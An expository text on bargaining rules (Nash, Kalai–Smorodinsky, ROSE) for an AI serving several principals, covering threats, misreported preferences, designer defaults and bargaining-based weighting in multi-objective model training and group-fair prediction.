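At the Nash solution, each principal's share is proportional to the percentage by which 1 per cent more money raises their utility. This is 1 per cent for principal 1 and, in the second row, half a per cent for principal 2. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove more generally that replacing one bargainer with another improves the Nash result exactly when the newcomer's utility responds more strongly, in percentage terms, at the old agreement.

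They use this to show that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile, because aversion to risks that include a breakdown of the talks matters most. They prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more averse to every risk except those involving a breakdown or a comparably bad deal, yet who gets more from every opponent under both rules.

A simpler case shows how this can happen under Nash. Let principal 2's utility from a budget share y be y up to 0.4 and 0.45 − 0.05e^(−20(y−0.4)) above it. This principal is risk-neutral among shares below 40 per cent, but among shares above that level it is at least 16 times as risk-averse as a principal with utility √y. The Nash solution gives it 42 per cent of the budget, compared with 33 per cent for the principal with utility √y. KS gives it only 31 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the other, because it reaches most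 of its ideal utility with little money.

Risk aversion can also help a party when the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that may leave a party worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept such an agreement. Suppose two principals each hold 1 unit of money and can invest both units in a project that pays 8 or nothing with equal probability. Two risk-neutral principals agree to take 4 each if the project succeeds. If principal 2's utility is instead √y, it needs more than 4 on success to prefer the project to keeping its unit, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give it about 4.97.

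Roth and Rothblum also identify cases in which risk aversion makes no difference. For instance, if principal 2 cares only whether one indivisible project goes ahead, its utility is always 0 or 1 after rescaling, whatever its attitude to risk. The results also depend on using an axiomatic rule. In Osborne's model of bargaining with incomplete information, greater risk aversion on one side can leave the opponent worse off.

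That bargaining would give a cautious principal less money does not settle whether it should receive less. An equal split of the budget would ignore risk attitudes. But a rule that uses only the set of possible utilities and the fallback cannot always prescribe an equal split, because physically different problems can produce the same set. *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) considers solutions that use more than utility information, such as the fifty-fifty split.

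### Options that grow with an AI's abilities

An AI that becomes more capable can offer its principals policies that it could not carry out before, and sometimes everyone gains. For example, if the AI's work doubles the budget from 1 to 2 units, each rule divides it in the same proportions as before, so under Nash principal 1 gets 1.33 units and principal 2 gets 0.67. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) reports that, with two people and a single good, both rules make everyone better off when the amount to divide grows, although this does not hold in general.

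Principal 2 shares in the growth only because its Nash weight rises from 0.536 to 0.620. An AI that kept the old weights would give principal 1 the entire extra unit, because principal 2's marginal utility falls as it gets more money and principal 1's does not.

Other improvements help one principal and hurt the other. Under Nash, party 2 in the 1975 example would rather the AI never learned to carry out the policy worth (1, 0.7). Under KS, principal 2 would rather the AI never found a way around the 70 per cent cap. Under both rules, however, each of two parties gets at least half of its largest possible gain, and new options cannot reduce that largest gain if the fallbacks stay the same. No expansion can therefore reduce a party's gain by more than half. A party loses nearly half if the AI could at first serve only that party and later learns to serve the other equally well, but only by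 serving the first party less.

The principals could rule out losses by treating the existing agreement as the fallback whenever new options appear. In the 1975 example, they would then bargain from (0.75, 0.75), and both rules would give (0.792, 0.763), with weights of 0.231 and 0.769. But the outcome would depend on the order in which the AI acquired its abilities. If all the options had been available from the start, the Nash solution would have been (1, 0.7), so two AIs with the same principals and abilities could end up with different policies.

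## How parties can push up their own weight with threats or false reports

Fallbacks and options sometimes change by accident, as when a principal receives an outside offer. A principal that knows how the rule responds to such changes can also exploit it. It can threaten to hurt another principal if the talks fail, which lowers that principal's fallback, or it can lie to the AI about its own fallback or preferences.

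### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his solution to situations in which the parties can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the game in two stages. In the first stage, each side independently commits to a threat, which is the strategy, possibly randomised, that it will follow if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). In the second stage, the parties receive the Nash solution for that point. They always reach an agreement, so neither side carries out its threat, and each chooses its threat only for its effect on the agreement.

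To see what each side wants, recall that weight times gain is the same for both parties at the Nash solution, so w₁(u₁ − d₁) = w₂(u₂ − d₂). Rearranging gives

w₁u₁ − w₂u₂ = w₁d₁ − w₂d₂.

All disagreement points with the same value of w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ lie on a straight line through the agreement and lead to that agreement. If a threat raises this value, principal 1's weighted gain at the old agreement falls below principal 2's. Moving the agreement in principal 1's favour then increases the product of the gains. Principal 1 therefore wants to maximise w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ and principal 2 wants to minimise it, so their interests are directly opposed. Abreu and Pearce report that the game has only one equilibrium payoff.

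The implied weights therefore also determine how much each party's losses count when one of them makes a threat. If carrying out a threat would make principal 1 lose c and principal 2 lose h, committing to it benefits principal 1 when w₂h > w₁c. In the budget example, w₁/w₂ is 0.866 when both fallbacks are zero. Principal 1 gains by committing to a small loss if principal 2 would lose more than 0.866 times as much. Principal 2 gains only if principal 1 would lose more than 1.155 times as much as principal 2, because losses to the party with the larger weight count for more.

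Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution, the exchange rate comes from the parties' largest possible gains instead of the weights. Both largest gains in the example are 1, so a threat that leaves the ideals unchanged benefits the party making it whenever it would hurt the other side more.

### Two threats

Suppose two principals who value money linearly are dividing $10,000, with fallbacks of zero. Each gets $5,000. Principal 1 then becomes able to impose a $1,000 loss on principal 2 at no cost to itself, so the fallbacks become $0 and −$1,000. The total gain from agreeing is now $11,000, which the Nash solution splits equally. Principal 2 ends up with $4,500 and principal 1 with $5,500, which is $500 more than it got without the threat. The weights are still equal because the frontier is a straight line with slope −1. The KS solution gives the same result if principal 2 can pay out of its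 own pocket. If principal 2 can lose only its share of the $10,000, the threat raises principal 1's payoff by $238.

With equal weights, each side tries to maximise its own fallback minus the other's. If the threat would cost principal 1 $400 to carry out, the difference is $600 and the threat earns only $300. Principal 2 might have a threat that would cost it $700 and principal 1 $500, but making that threat would lower principal 2's payoff by another $100. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, note that their version of the solution for any number of players also counts the costs that "spoilers" impose on themselves.

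In the budget example, a threat changes the weights. Suppose principal 1 can threaten to destroy something that principal 2 owns and values half as much as the whole budget. The threat lowers principal 2's fallback from 0 to −0.5.

| | Principal 1's share before | After | Principal 1's weight before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.811 | 0.464 | 0.535 |
| KS | 0.618 | 0.699 | 0.447 | 0.477 |

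Under Nash, principal 2's weight is one divided by its gain from the agreement. The threat lowers this weight by raising the gain to 0.934, even though principal 2 receives less money than before. Under KS, each principal's weight is its multiplier divided by its largest possible gain. Principal 1's multiplier falls from 0.447 to 0.378, but its weight relative to principal 2's rises because principal 2's largest possible gain increases from 1 to 1.5.

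A larger threat gets a principal a larger share of the budget. If principal 1 could lower principal 2's fallback to −5, it would get 99 per cent of the budget under Nash and 89 per cent under KS. Both rules still guarantee each principal half of its largest possible gain, but threats make this guarantee worthless. Principal 2's largest possible gain would be 6, and half of that would guarantee it a utility of only −2, which is worse than getting no money.

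### The objection to rewarding threats

A principal can gain from being able to harm others, even when the harm itself does nothing for it. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that a rule that allows this "incentivizes everyone to invent increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes". An AI that applied the rule would give its principals a reason to acquire weapons against each other, even if nobody ever used them.

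Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more actions should never make a player worse off, which is used to justify the threat solution when players can pay each other. Suppose a player could do nothing except carry out its harshest threat. A sensible opponent would accept the threat solution to avoid it. By the axiom, the player must do at least as well when it also has milder actions. But people may reasonably refuse to pay a rival who could choose not to hurt them, even if they would pay one who had no choice. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. Installing a steering wheel can make the first driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that the first driver swerve some of the time.

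Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) defend the opposite view as a prediction. They argue that if players can transfer money, it is reasonable to expect them to cooperate and divide the total according to their threat powers. This may describe how companies or countries bargain, but it does not settle whether an AI should reproduce those outcomes between people it is meant to serve.

### Fallbacks from real conflict

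One fix is to set the fallback to what the parties would actually do if the talks failed. Diffractor suggests using an equilibrium of the game without an agreement, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. If inflicting the $1,000 loss would cost principal 1 even one cent, principal 1 would not do it once the talks had failed, so the fallback would not include the loss. If inflicting it would cost nothing, principal 1 would be indifferent, and the designer would need another rule to exclude it.

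Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can coordinate on a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring it. They are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and a mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. But a game can have many of them. In Chicken, only the first driver swerves in one equilibrium and only the second swerves in another, so the choice of equilibrium largely determines which party the bargain favors.

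Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, also start from the real conflict but recalculate its outcome as the dispute narrows. In their example, two siblings divide an inheritance of €10. A legal fight would leave the stronger sibling with €2 and the weaker with €1, and waste the other €7. They can therefore agree to divide €3 in that way and argue only about the rest. A fight over the €7 would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker, and repeating this step leads to a division of €6.67 and €3.33. The Nash and KS solutions would split the €7 equally, giving €5.50 and €4.50. This method ignores threats that nobody would carry out, but it rewards strength in an actual fight more than Nash or KS does, so an AI that used it would favour the principal with the better lawyer.

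### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, for games in which players can pay each other. With two players, a coin toss decides who moves first. The first player commits to an action and pays the second just enough that the response best for the pair leaves the second no worse off than a selfish response would. If a different joint plan would produce a larger total, the second player proposes it and keeps the extra. Each player's value is the average of its payoffs over the two orders.

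The first player now gains nothing from a button that takes $1,000 from the other player no matter what the other player does. Pressing it lowers the total by $1,000, but it also lowers what the other player could get alone by $1,000, so the amount the first player can extract stays the same.

In an ordinary bargaining problem, Diffractor's condition amounts to making weight times sacrifice equal for both parties, as in Nalebuff's version of the Nash solution. So principal 1 again gets five ninths of the budget, with a weight of 0.429. Lowering principal 2's fallback to −0.5 changes neither number, because both ideals are still 1.

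The ROSE value does not stop every threat. Suppose principal 2 already owns something that secures it a utility of 0.4, so principal 1 can get at most 84 per cent of the budget. Principal 1 then gets 45 per cent. If it can threaten to destroy principal 2's property, its ideal returns to 1 and its share rises to 56 per cent. Diffractor also notes that conditional threats, which hurt the other side only if it refuses to cooperate, can still benefit the threatener. The benefit depends on how much the threatener gains from compliance, not on how much harm it could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, and the parties must then choose among them.

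### A default set by the designer

The designer of an AI could instead decide what the AI will do when its principals disagree, and use that as the fallback whatever anyone threatens. For example, the AI could give each principal a quarter of the budget and leave the rest unspent. The fallback utilities are then 0.25 for principal 1 and 0.5 for principal 2, and the Nash solution gives 52 per cent of the money and a weight of 0.419 to principal 1. If the default is to spend nothing, principal 1 gets 67 per cent and a weight of 0.464.

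Choosing the default is thus a way of choosing the weights. The designer could obtain any efficient outcome by making it the default, since nothing would be left to bargain over. The choice is easier to defend if the designer makes it before anyone knows which principal it will favour.

The default should also not depend on anything the principals can influence. If the default is the situation when talks start, a principal can gain by damaging the other's position beforehand. If the default is that the AI does nothing, there is a similar problem, because the principals may then be free to hurt each other. A fixed allocation of resources that the AI controls is safer.

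A fixed default can also differ from what the principals would have without the AI. If principal 1 could get a utility of 0.8 on its own, it would rather leave than accept 52 per cent of the budget. A designer who wants principal 1 to stay has to account for its real alternative, which gives principal 1 a reason to exaggerate that alternative.

### Can a committed party insist on its threat?

All these repairs assume that the AI can disregard harsher fallbacks. A commenter on Diffractor's post objects that agents can choose any policy, so a driver in Chicken can choose always to go straight if bargaining fails. This is the best policy if the other driver will predictably give way. The commenter links this to updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Limiting the fallback to equilibria does not exclude such a driver,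 because one driver going straight while the other swerves is an equilibrium.

In the budget example, suppose the AI ignores principal 1's threat and gives principal 2 a third of the money. If principal 1 has truly bound itself to do the damage, principal 2 ends up with 0.577 − 0.5 = 0.077, compared with 0.434 if the AI had given in, so once principal 1 is committed, principal 2 would prefer the AI to give in. Before that, principal 2 is better off with an AI that is known never to give in, as long as carrying out the threat would leave principal 1 worse off. Much of the dispute is about whether the AI or the threatener commits first, and whether the other side knows it.

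Theoretical results give the reply some support. In *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, Mao (1993) let players decide whether to commit to their threats. The outcome was essentially the same as Nash's with two players, but not with more. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled the negotiation as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown. Without commitment, they got different results and could recover the original ones only by adding assumptions.

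In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, reputation can take the place of a binding commitment. Two players interact repeatedly and can sign enforceable contracts at any time. There is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, and rational players can pretend to be stubborn. Each then waits for the other to give in. If one player hurts the opponent during the wait, the opponent will hold out only if that player is more likely to give in soon. When the player still doesn't give in, the opponent becomes convinced more quickly that the player is stubborn. If stubborn types are very unlikely, a player can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side agrees.

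This result requires that one of the possible stubborn types makes exactly this demand. Unlike in Nash's game, the players can carry out their threats while they wait, so a long dispute mediated by an AI could cause real damage. Abreu and Pearce later gave Nash's two-stage game a firmer foundation in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), and argued that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games.

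### False fallbacks and ideals

A principal without a threat can still mislead the AI. If principal 1 falsely claims a fallback of 0.4, the Nash solution gives it 80 per cent of the budget and a weight of 0.528, exactly as if the claim were true. But if both principals exaggerate, their claims may be incompatible. If principal 1 claims 0.8 and principal 2 claims 0.6, meeting both claims would take 80 and 36 per cent of the budget, so the AI would conclude that no agreement can satisfy both, even though both real fallbacks are zero. If the claims require exactly 100 per cent of the budget, the reported fallbacks alone determine the split.

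Whether a principal gains by understating its ideal depends on the rule. If principal 1 claims that 70 per cent of the budget would satisfy it completely, its share falls to 50 per cent under KS and stays at two thirds under Nash, just as it did with the 70 per cent cap. Under KS it would gain instead by persuading the AI that principal 2 is easy to satisfy. Under relative utilitarianism, a principal can gain by understating its own ideal. If principal 1 claims that 83 per cent of the budget would satisfy it completely, it gets the full 83 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if it tells the truth.

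### False attitudes to risk

Both rules give principal 2 less money because it is risk-averse, so it can raise its share to 50 per cent by pretending to be risk-neutral. The AI would then calculate equal weights, but under principal 2's true utility the even split implies weights of 0.414 for principal 1 and 0.586 for principal 2.

Economists study false reports with distortion games, in which each party chooses a utility function to report and a bargaining rule treats the reports as true. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed the division of a single good. According to Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, a party's best choice under the Nash solution is always to report the least risk-averse utility function consistent with its ranking of outcomes, provided everyone knows the parties' rankings but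 not their attitudes to risk. With one good, both parties therefore claim to be risk-neutral and split it equally. The models allow only concave utility functions, so nobody can claim to love risk. An AI that accepted claims to love risk would need some other limit on what parties can report.

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no report is best regardless of what the other side does. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) considers two people dividing goods under a class of rules that includes both Nash and KS. Another way to divide the goods would be to give both people the same amount of money and let them buy goods at market-clearing prices, with neither allowed to buy more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that any division this market could produce, given their true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome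 under the bargaining rules when both people can misreport their preferences.

For example, suppose an AI divides its computing time and its staff time between two principals. Principal 1 values all the computing time at 3 and all the staff time at 1, and principal 2 values them at 2 and 1. With honest reports, KS gives principal 1 71 per cent of the computing time and principal 2 the rest of both resources. With equal incomes and market prices, principal 1 buys 75 per cent of the computing time. In the corresponding equilibrium, both principals report that computing time is worth twice as much as staff time, so the frontier they describe is a straight line. Honest reports under the Nash solution also give 75 per cent to principal 1, so the choice between the two rules makes no difference in this equilibrium.

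Kıbrıs extended the results to exchange economies and public goods with more than two people, and to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody below their fallback. These equal-income or market outcomes are not the only equilibria, and lying can also lead to an inefficient result. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could steer people towards the good equilibria by accepting only linear utility functions. The proof that this works for several people requires everyone to prefer having some of every good to lacking any one of them. An AI that accepted only linear utility functions would no longer learn its principals' attitudes to risk, and its weights would describe their reports rather than their actual preferences.

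### What an AI could check

An AI can check a principal's claimed fallback against evidence such as a written offer, a bank balance or an existing contract. The AI may also know which policies it can carry out, and therefore the most money or computing time each principal could get. Past choices can show which outcomes a principal prefers, but a principal that expects the AI to study its choices can choose strategically. The AI will find it harder to check how much a principal would suffer from a loss, or whether the principal would carry out a threat.

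Attitudes to risk are especially hard to check, because the obvious test is easy to evade. If principal 2 claims to be risk-neutral, the AI could replace its half of the money with a 50 per cent chance of the whole budget, which a risk-neutral principal would value equally. Principal 2's true expected utility would then be 0.5, less than the 0.577 it would have received under Nash for telling the truth. But principal 2 can avoid the lottery by reporting the utility function y^0.99. The AI would then conclude that principal 2 slightly prefers a certain payment, and would give it 49.7 per cent of the money.

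### What fixed weights would prevent

An AI with fixed weights maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ without using fallbacks or ideals. Once the weights are set, a principal can't gain by threatening another or overstating its fallback, unless the AI must also keep that principal from leaving.

Other lies are more profitable under fixed weights than under Nash or KS. Doubling the utilities it reports gains principal 2 nothing under Nash or KS, but wins it the whole budget under fixed weights of 1 and 1. Rescaling each report to run from 0 to 1 prevents this but not every exaggeration. Principal 2 could claim to value money linearly and to be fully satisfied with 99 per cent of the budget. Each unit of money would seem worth about 1 per cent more to principal 2 than to principal 1, so the AI would give principal 2 the full 99 per cent. The same report would get it only about half of the budget under Nash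 or KS.

To avoid this, the designer would have to fix the utility functions as well as the weights, or measure utility by something the principals cannot easily distort. To gain from lies or threats, principals would then have to make them while the designer is setting the weights. If the designer derives the weights from a Nash bargain over the budget, principal 1's threat raises its weight from 0.464 to 0.535. It keeps that weight in later decisions, where it could gain far more than in the original bargain. For example, if the principals later divide a second budget that both value linearly in the same units, a weight of 0.535 gives principal 1 all of it, while its original weight would have given it nothing.

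A designer can examine a single set of reports more carefully than an AI can examine a new set for every decision. The designer could also choose equal weights without any bargaining, which would make threats between the principals pointless. The principals would still have reason to argue about the units the AI uses to measure their utilities.

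## Bargaining weights computed during the training of AI models

Some methods for training AI models use bargaining rules, and several recompute the parties' weights at every step. The parties are usually objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, or groups of people for whom the model makes predictions. Objectives cannot threaten each other, leave the training run or lie about their preferences, so these methods show how the weights behave when nobody tries to influence them.

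### A Nash bargain at every training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each objective has a gradient, which lists how fast the objective improves as each parameter increases. The simplest way to train on several objectives is to add their gradients together using fixed weights.

Navon and colleagues' *Multi-task learning as a bargaining game* (2022) introduces Nash-MTL (multi-task learning), which treats each training step as a bargain between the objectives, with no update as the fallback. If vᵢ is objective i's gradient and Δ is the update, the objective's gain is the inner product vᵢ·Δ, a first-order approximation of its improvement. A limit on the length of Δ keeps the gains finite.

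As in any Nash bargain, the best update maximises a weighted sum of the gains, with weights αᵢ = 1/gᵢ. Among updates of a given length, the one that does so points the same way as α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ. If we choose the length so that Δ equals this sum, objective i's gain is the sum of (vᵢ·vⱼ)αⱼ over all objectives j. With G as the table of all the inner products vᵢ·vⱼ, this gain is (Gα)ᵢ, and the weights must satisfy

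αᵢ(Gα)ᵢ = 1 for every objective i.

Suppose two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. Then G has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so α₁² = 1 and 4α₂² = 1, and the weights are 1 and ½. The update moves equally far along both gradients, and the gains are 1 and 2. An unweighted sum of the gradients, scaled to the same length, would give gains of 0.63 and 2.53.

With two objectives, the weights are αᵢ = 1/(|vᵢ|√(1+c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients v₁ and v₂. Nash-MTL therefore scales both gradients to the same length and moves in the direction halfway between them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution selects the same direction because the scaled problem is symmetric in the two objectives.

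The two rules can differ when there are more than two objectives. Suppose a designer lists one objective twice and a second objective once, the two objectives' gradients are at right angles, and all gradients have length 1. Under Nash, the two copies get weights of 0.71 each and the other objective gets 1, so the update moves 1.41 times as far in the duplicated direction as in the other. Under KS, it moves equally far in both. Whoever decides how finely to split the objectives can therefore change the Nash update without changing any weight by hand.

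### Why the weights need limits

The formula gives an objective a very large weight when it has almost nothing left to gain, because its gradient is tiny and its weight is one divided by a tiny number. Both weights are also very large when two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so that c is close to −1. At c = −0.99, the weights are ten times as large as when the gradients are at right angles, and the update is the same length but improves each objective only a tenth as much.

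Training estimates gradients from a sample of the model's outputs, so a tiny gradient may be mostly noise, but Nash-MTL would still scale it up to the same length as the others. Lu and Jiang's *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) therefore keeps every weight between 10⁻⁸ and 1,000. The upper limit cuts an objective's contribution to a tenth if its gradient has length 0.0001 and is at right angles to the others.

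The limits remove one attraction of the Nash solution, its independence from the units of each reward. Multiplying an objective's reward by ten normally has no effect on the update, but it does when the upper limit applies. The designer therefore has to choose between making the update independent of units and being able to ignore very weak interests.

### Nash weights in language-model training

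Lu and Jiang tested Nash-MTL and eight other ways of combining objectives on small language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Nash-MTL computes a separate gradient for each objective, then approximates the weights in 20 rounds of adjustment, starting from the previous step's weights.

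The objectives on a set of mathematics problems were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Clarity meant showing an answer with visible steps, and conciseness meant being shorter than the average of all earlier answers in the run. Lu and Jiang looked for interference, which they define as one objective falling substantially from its peak while another improves.

The results depended more on the model than on the method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, equal fixed weights lost 20 percentage points of accuracy from the peak, while Nash-MTL improved all three objectives. On two versions of the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL lost at least 10 points, as did every other existing method except one that barely learned. Equal weights lost 14 and 16 points on these models. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each update, Nash-MTL again interfered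 with accuracy on both Qwen2.5 models.

Another test used prompts whose instructions a program can check. Helpfulness was measured by the length of the answer, up to 150 words, so it conflicted with conciseness. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three runs.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
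| Fixed at 45, 30 and 25 per cent | 0.954 ± 0.011 | 0.626 ± 0.003 | 0.923 ± 0.019 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |
| COVER | 0.729 ± 0.026 | 0.714 ± 0.018 | 0.890 ± 0.024 |
| COVER's average weights, fixed | 0.764 ± 0.001 | 0.676 ± 0.020 | 0.863 ± 0.041 |

Helpfulness varied about ten times as much between runs under Nash-MTL as under equal weights. One possible reason is that the gradients for longer and shorter answers were nearly opposite, which is when the Nash weights are least stable. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between gradients only on the mathematics problems, where they found little conflict.

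Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when the update does too little to favour answers that score well on that objective. COVER scored slightly higher on instruction following than training with its average weights held fixed, which Lu and Jiang take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. The evidence is weak, since the difference is 0.04 over three runs and the fixed weights did better on helpfulness.

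A Nash bargain gives every objective a positive gain from every update, but this calculation holds only for a small step and for the sampled answers, so it does not rule out Nash-MTL's loss of accuracy. Lu and Jiang found the same limit in their own test, which predicts an objective's next change from how its reward varies with the combined score. Under equal weights, the test predicted almost no declines on the mathematics problems, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

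Even if every step went exactly as calculated, a series of small Nash bargains would not necessarily reach the Nash solution for the whole budget. Suppose training starts with almost none of the budget spent and the parameters are the amounts of money that the two principals receive. The gradients are at right angles, so every step gives both principals the same extra amount, and the budget runs out at an even split. If the parameters are instead principal 1's money and the square root of principal 2's, every step raises both utilities equally, and training ends at the KS solution, where principal 1 has 61.8 per cent. Neither run reaches the Nash solution, where principal 1 has 66.7 per cent, and the two results differ only because the designer wrote down the policy differently.

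Principals who supplied their own objectives could also exploit Nash-MTL by exaggerating their disagreement. If two principals' true gradients are at right angles, each gets 71 per cent of the gain it would get from an update of the same length along its own gradient. Principal 1 could instead report a gradient at 120 degrees to principal 2's. The update would then turn towards principal 1's true gradient, giving principal 1 87 per cent and principal 2 only 50. Experiments with objectives such as accuracy and conciseness can't show how often principals would do this, because those objectives have no principals to misreport them.

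### Learning from the answers that people pick

Training can reach a weighted Nash solution even if nobody calculates the weights. This can happen when people with different tastes choose which of a model's answers to keep, and the model repeatedly learns from those answers.

Suppose the model gives answer x with probability q(x), and group i makes a share pᵢ of the choices. Each chooser sees a large batch of answers and picks one with a probability proportional to its value to that group, uᵢ(x). Let Uᵢ be the average value of the model's answers to group i. A model that learns to imitate the chosen answers then gives answer x with probability

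q(x) × [p₁u₁(x)/U₁ + … + pₙuₙ(x)/Uₙ].

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of the groups' values for the answer. Its weights, pᵢ/Uᵢ, are those of the asymmetric Nash solution with fallbacks of zero and bargaining powers pᵢ. Answers for which the sum is above 1 become more common, and those for which it is below 1 become rarer. Each round raises p₁ log U₁ + … + pₙ log Uₙ by at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old, a measure of how much they changed. The model therefore keeps moving towards this Nash solution, provided that it gives every answer some chance at the start.

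In the earlier example with 20 parties and the policies A, B and C, a single round reaches the Nash solution if each party makes the same number of choices. A compromise takes more rounds to reach. For example, two equally large groups might each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If the model starts with equal probabilities, the probability of the compromise rises from 33 per cent to 41, 49 and 58 per cent in the next three rounds, and eventually the model gives only the compromise.

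Each group's bargaining power here is its share of the choices, not of the people, so a group that makes twice as many choices per person counts twice as much. Choosers can also gain by misstating their preferences. If the members of one group choose as though the compromise were worth only 0.4 to them, the model gives their favourite answer a sixth of the time. Their average value rises from 0.70 to 0.75, and the other group's falls to 0.58. The calculation assumes large batches, perfect imitation and tastes that stay the same while the model changes.

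### One predictor for several groups

Lu and Jiang's mathematics results allow a rough estimate of the fractions of possible gain that the KS solution equalises, because they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.535 when trained alone but only to 0.359 with equal weights, about two thirds of its possible gain. Clarity reached its full possible gain with equal weights. Conciseness started at its maximum score, so it could not improve and a KS rule would have to leave it out.

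*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the KS solution to a predictor that serves several groups of people. A group's utility is the negative of its average prediction error, measured by a loss function. The fallback is a baseline predictor that ignores everything known about the individual, such as one that predicts the average income for everyone. The ideal point consists of each group's utility under the best predictor for that group alone.

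Their main example uses 2018 census data from North Dakota to predict workers' incomes from their age. Age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for those of white workers. Han and colleagues compare the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap between any group's error and the lowest error it could have.

| Rule | White workers | Non-white workers |
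|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| KS | 57% | 57% |

The percentages are fractions of the improvement each group could get over a predictor that ignores age. Minimax regret gives white workers worse predictions than that predictor does, because it compares the groups' shortfalls in a common unit. If non-white workers can gain 1 unit, white workers can gain about 0.1. Minimax regret leaves white workers 0.17 units short of their best predictions and non-white workers 0.18 units short. These shortfalls are nearly equal in units, but they are about 170% of what white workers could gain and 18% of what non-white workers could gain.

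Such differences are common. Han and colleagues compared two groups, divided by sex or by race, in each of the 50 states with four predictors of income, for a total of 400 cases. The groups' achievable improvements were within 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of cases, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent.

For linear models, the KS solution is found by trying 10,001 different weights on the two groups' errors, which traces the whole frontier, and selecting the predictor that gives both groups the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. The weight that produced this predictor is its implied weight. For other models, the weights change during training, and the group with the lowest fraction gains weight relative to the others. The weights settle only when the fractions are equal, and they then serve as the KS multipliers.

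Han and colleagues prove four main results:

- If the loss function is convex and the set of predictors is convex and compact, lotteries between predictors add nothing to the frontier. The predictor whose parameters are the average of two others' is at least as good for every group as a coin toss between them.
- No group does worse than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the available predictors. The baseline gives every group a fraction of zero, so the KS solution, which maximises the smallest fraction, cannot give any group less.
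- With two groups, the method is the only one that satisfies the KS axioms. With more groups, the lexicographic version satisfies Imai's modified list.
- When the method learns from n examples per group, the worst-off group's fraction falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n.

The last guarantee gets weaker as the smallest achievable improvement shrinks, because the method divides by that improvement. A group with almost nothing to gain causes a problem similar to that of an objective with a tiny gradient in Nash-MTL.

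They also argue that, unlike the Nash solution, the KS solution ensures that adding predictors helps every group. But the monotonicity axiom does not apply when the other group's ideal improves too, as it normally would if the designer added education to a model that used only age.

Their ideal point also differs from the usual one, since it counts a group's best predictor even if that predictor leaves others worse off than the baseline. In North Dakota, the best predictor for non-white workers leaves white workers worse off in this way. The usual definition would give non-white workers a lower ideal and move the compromise towards white workers.

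Han and colleagues insist that the designer fix the baseline before the bargain. They argue that a predictor that already reflects a compromise makes a poor baseline, because the possible gain would no longer measure how much there is to learn about a group, and a group content with the old compromise would have no reason to bargain. Nash-MTL does nearly the opposite, since its fallback at every step is the model that the previous bargains produced. The income data can't be used to test the argument about incentives, because the analysts measure each group's errors and no worker can refuse the predictor or misstate how much it helps.

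### A separate bargain for each loan

A model can also apply a bargaining rule after training, each time it makes a decision. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) propose a system that predicts the outcome of each possible action, estimates how much each stakeholder would value that outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and then selects an action using a compromise rule. They compared the Nash and KS solutions with three other rules, which choose the action with the largest minimum value, the largest sum of logarithms (the Nash solution with fallbacks of zero), or the smallest distance from everyone's ideal.

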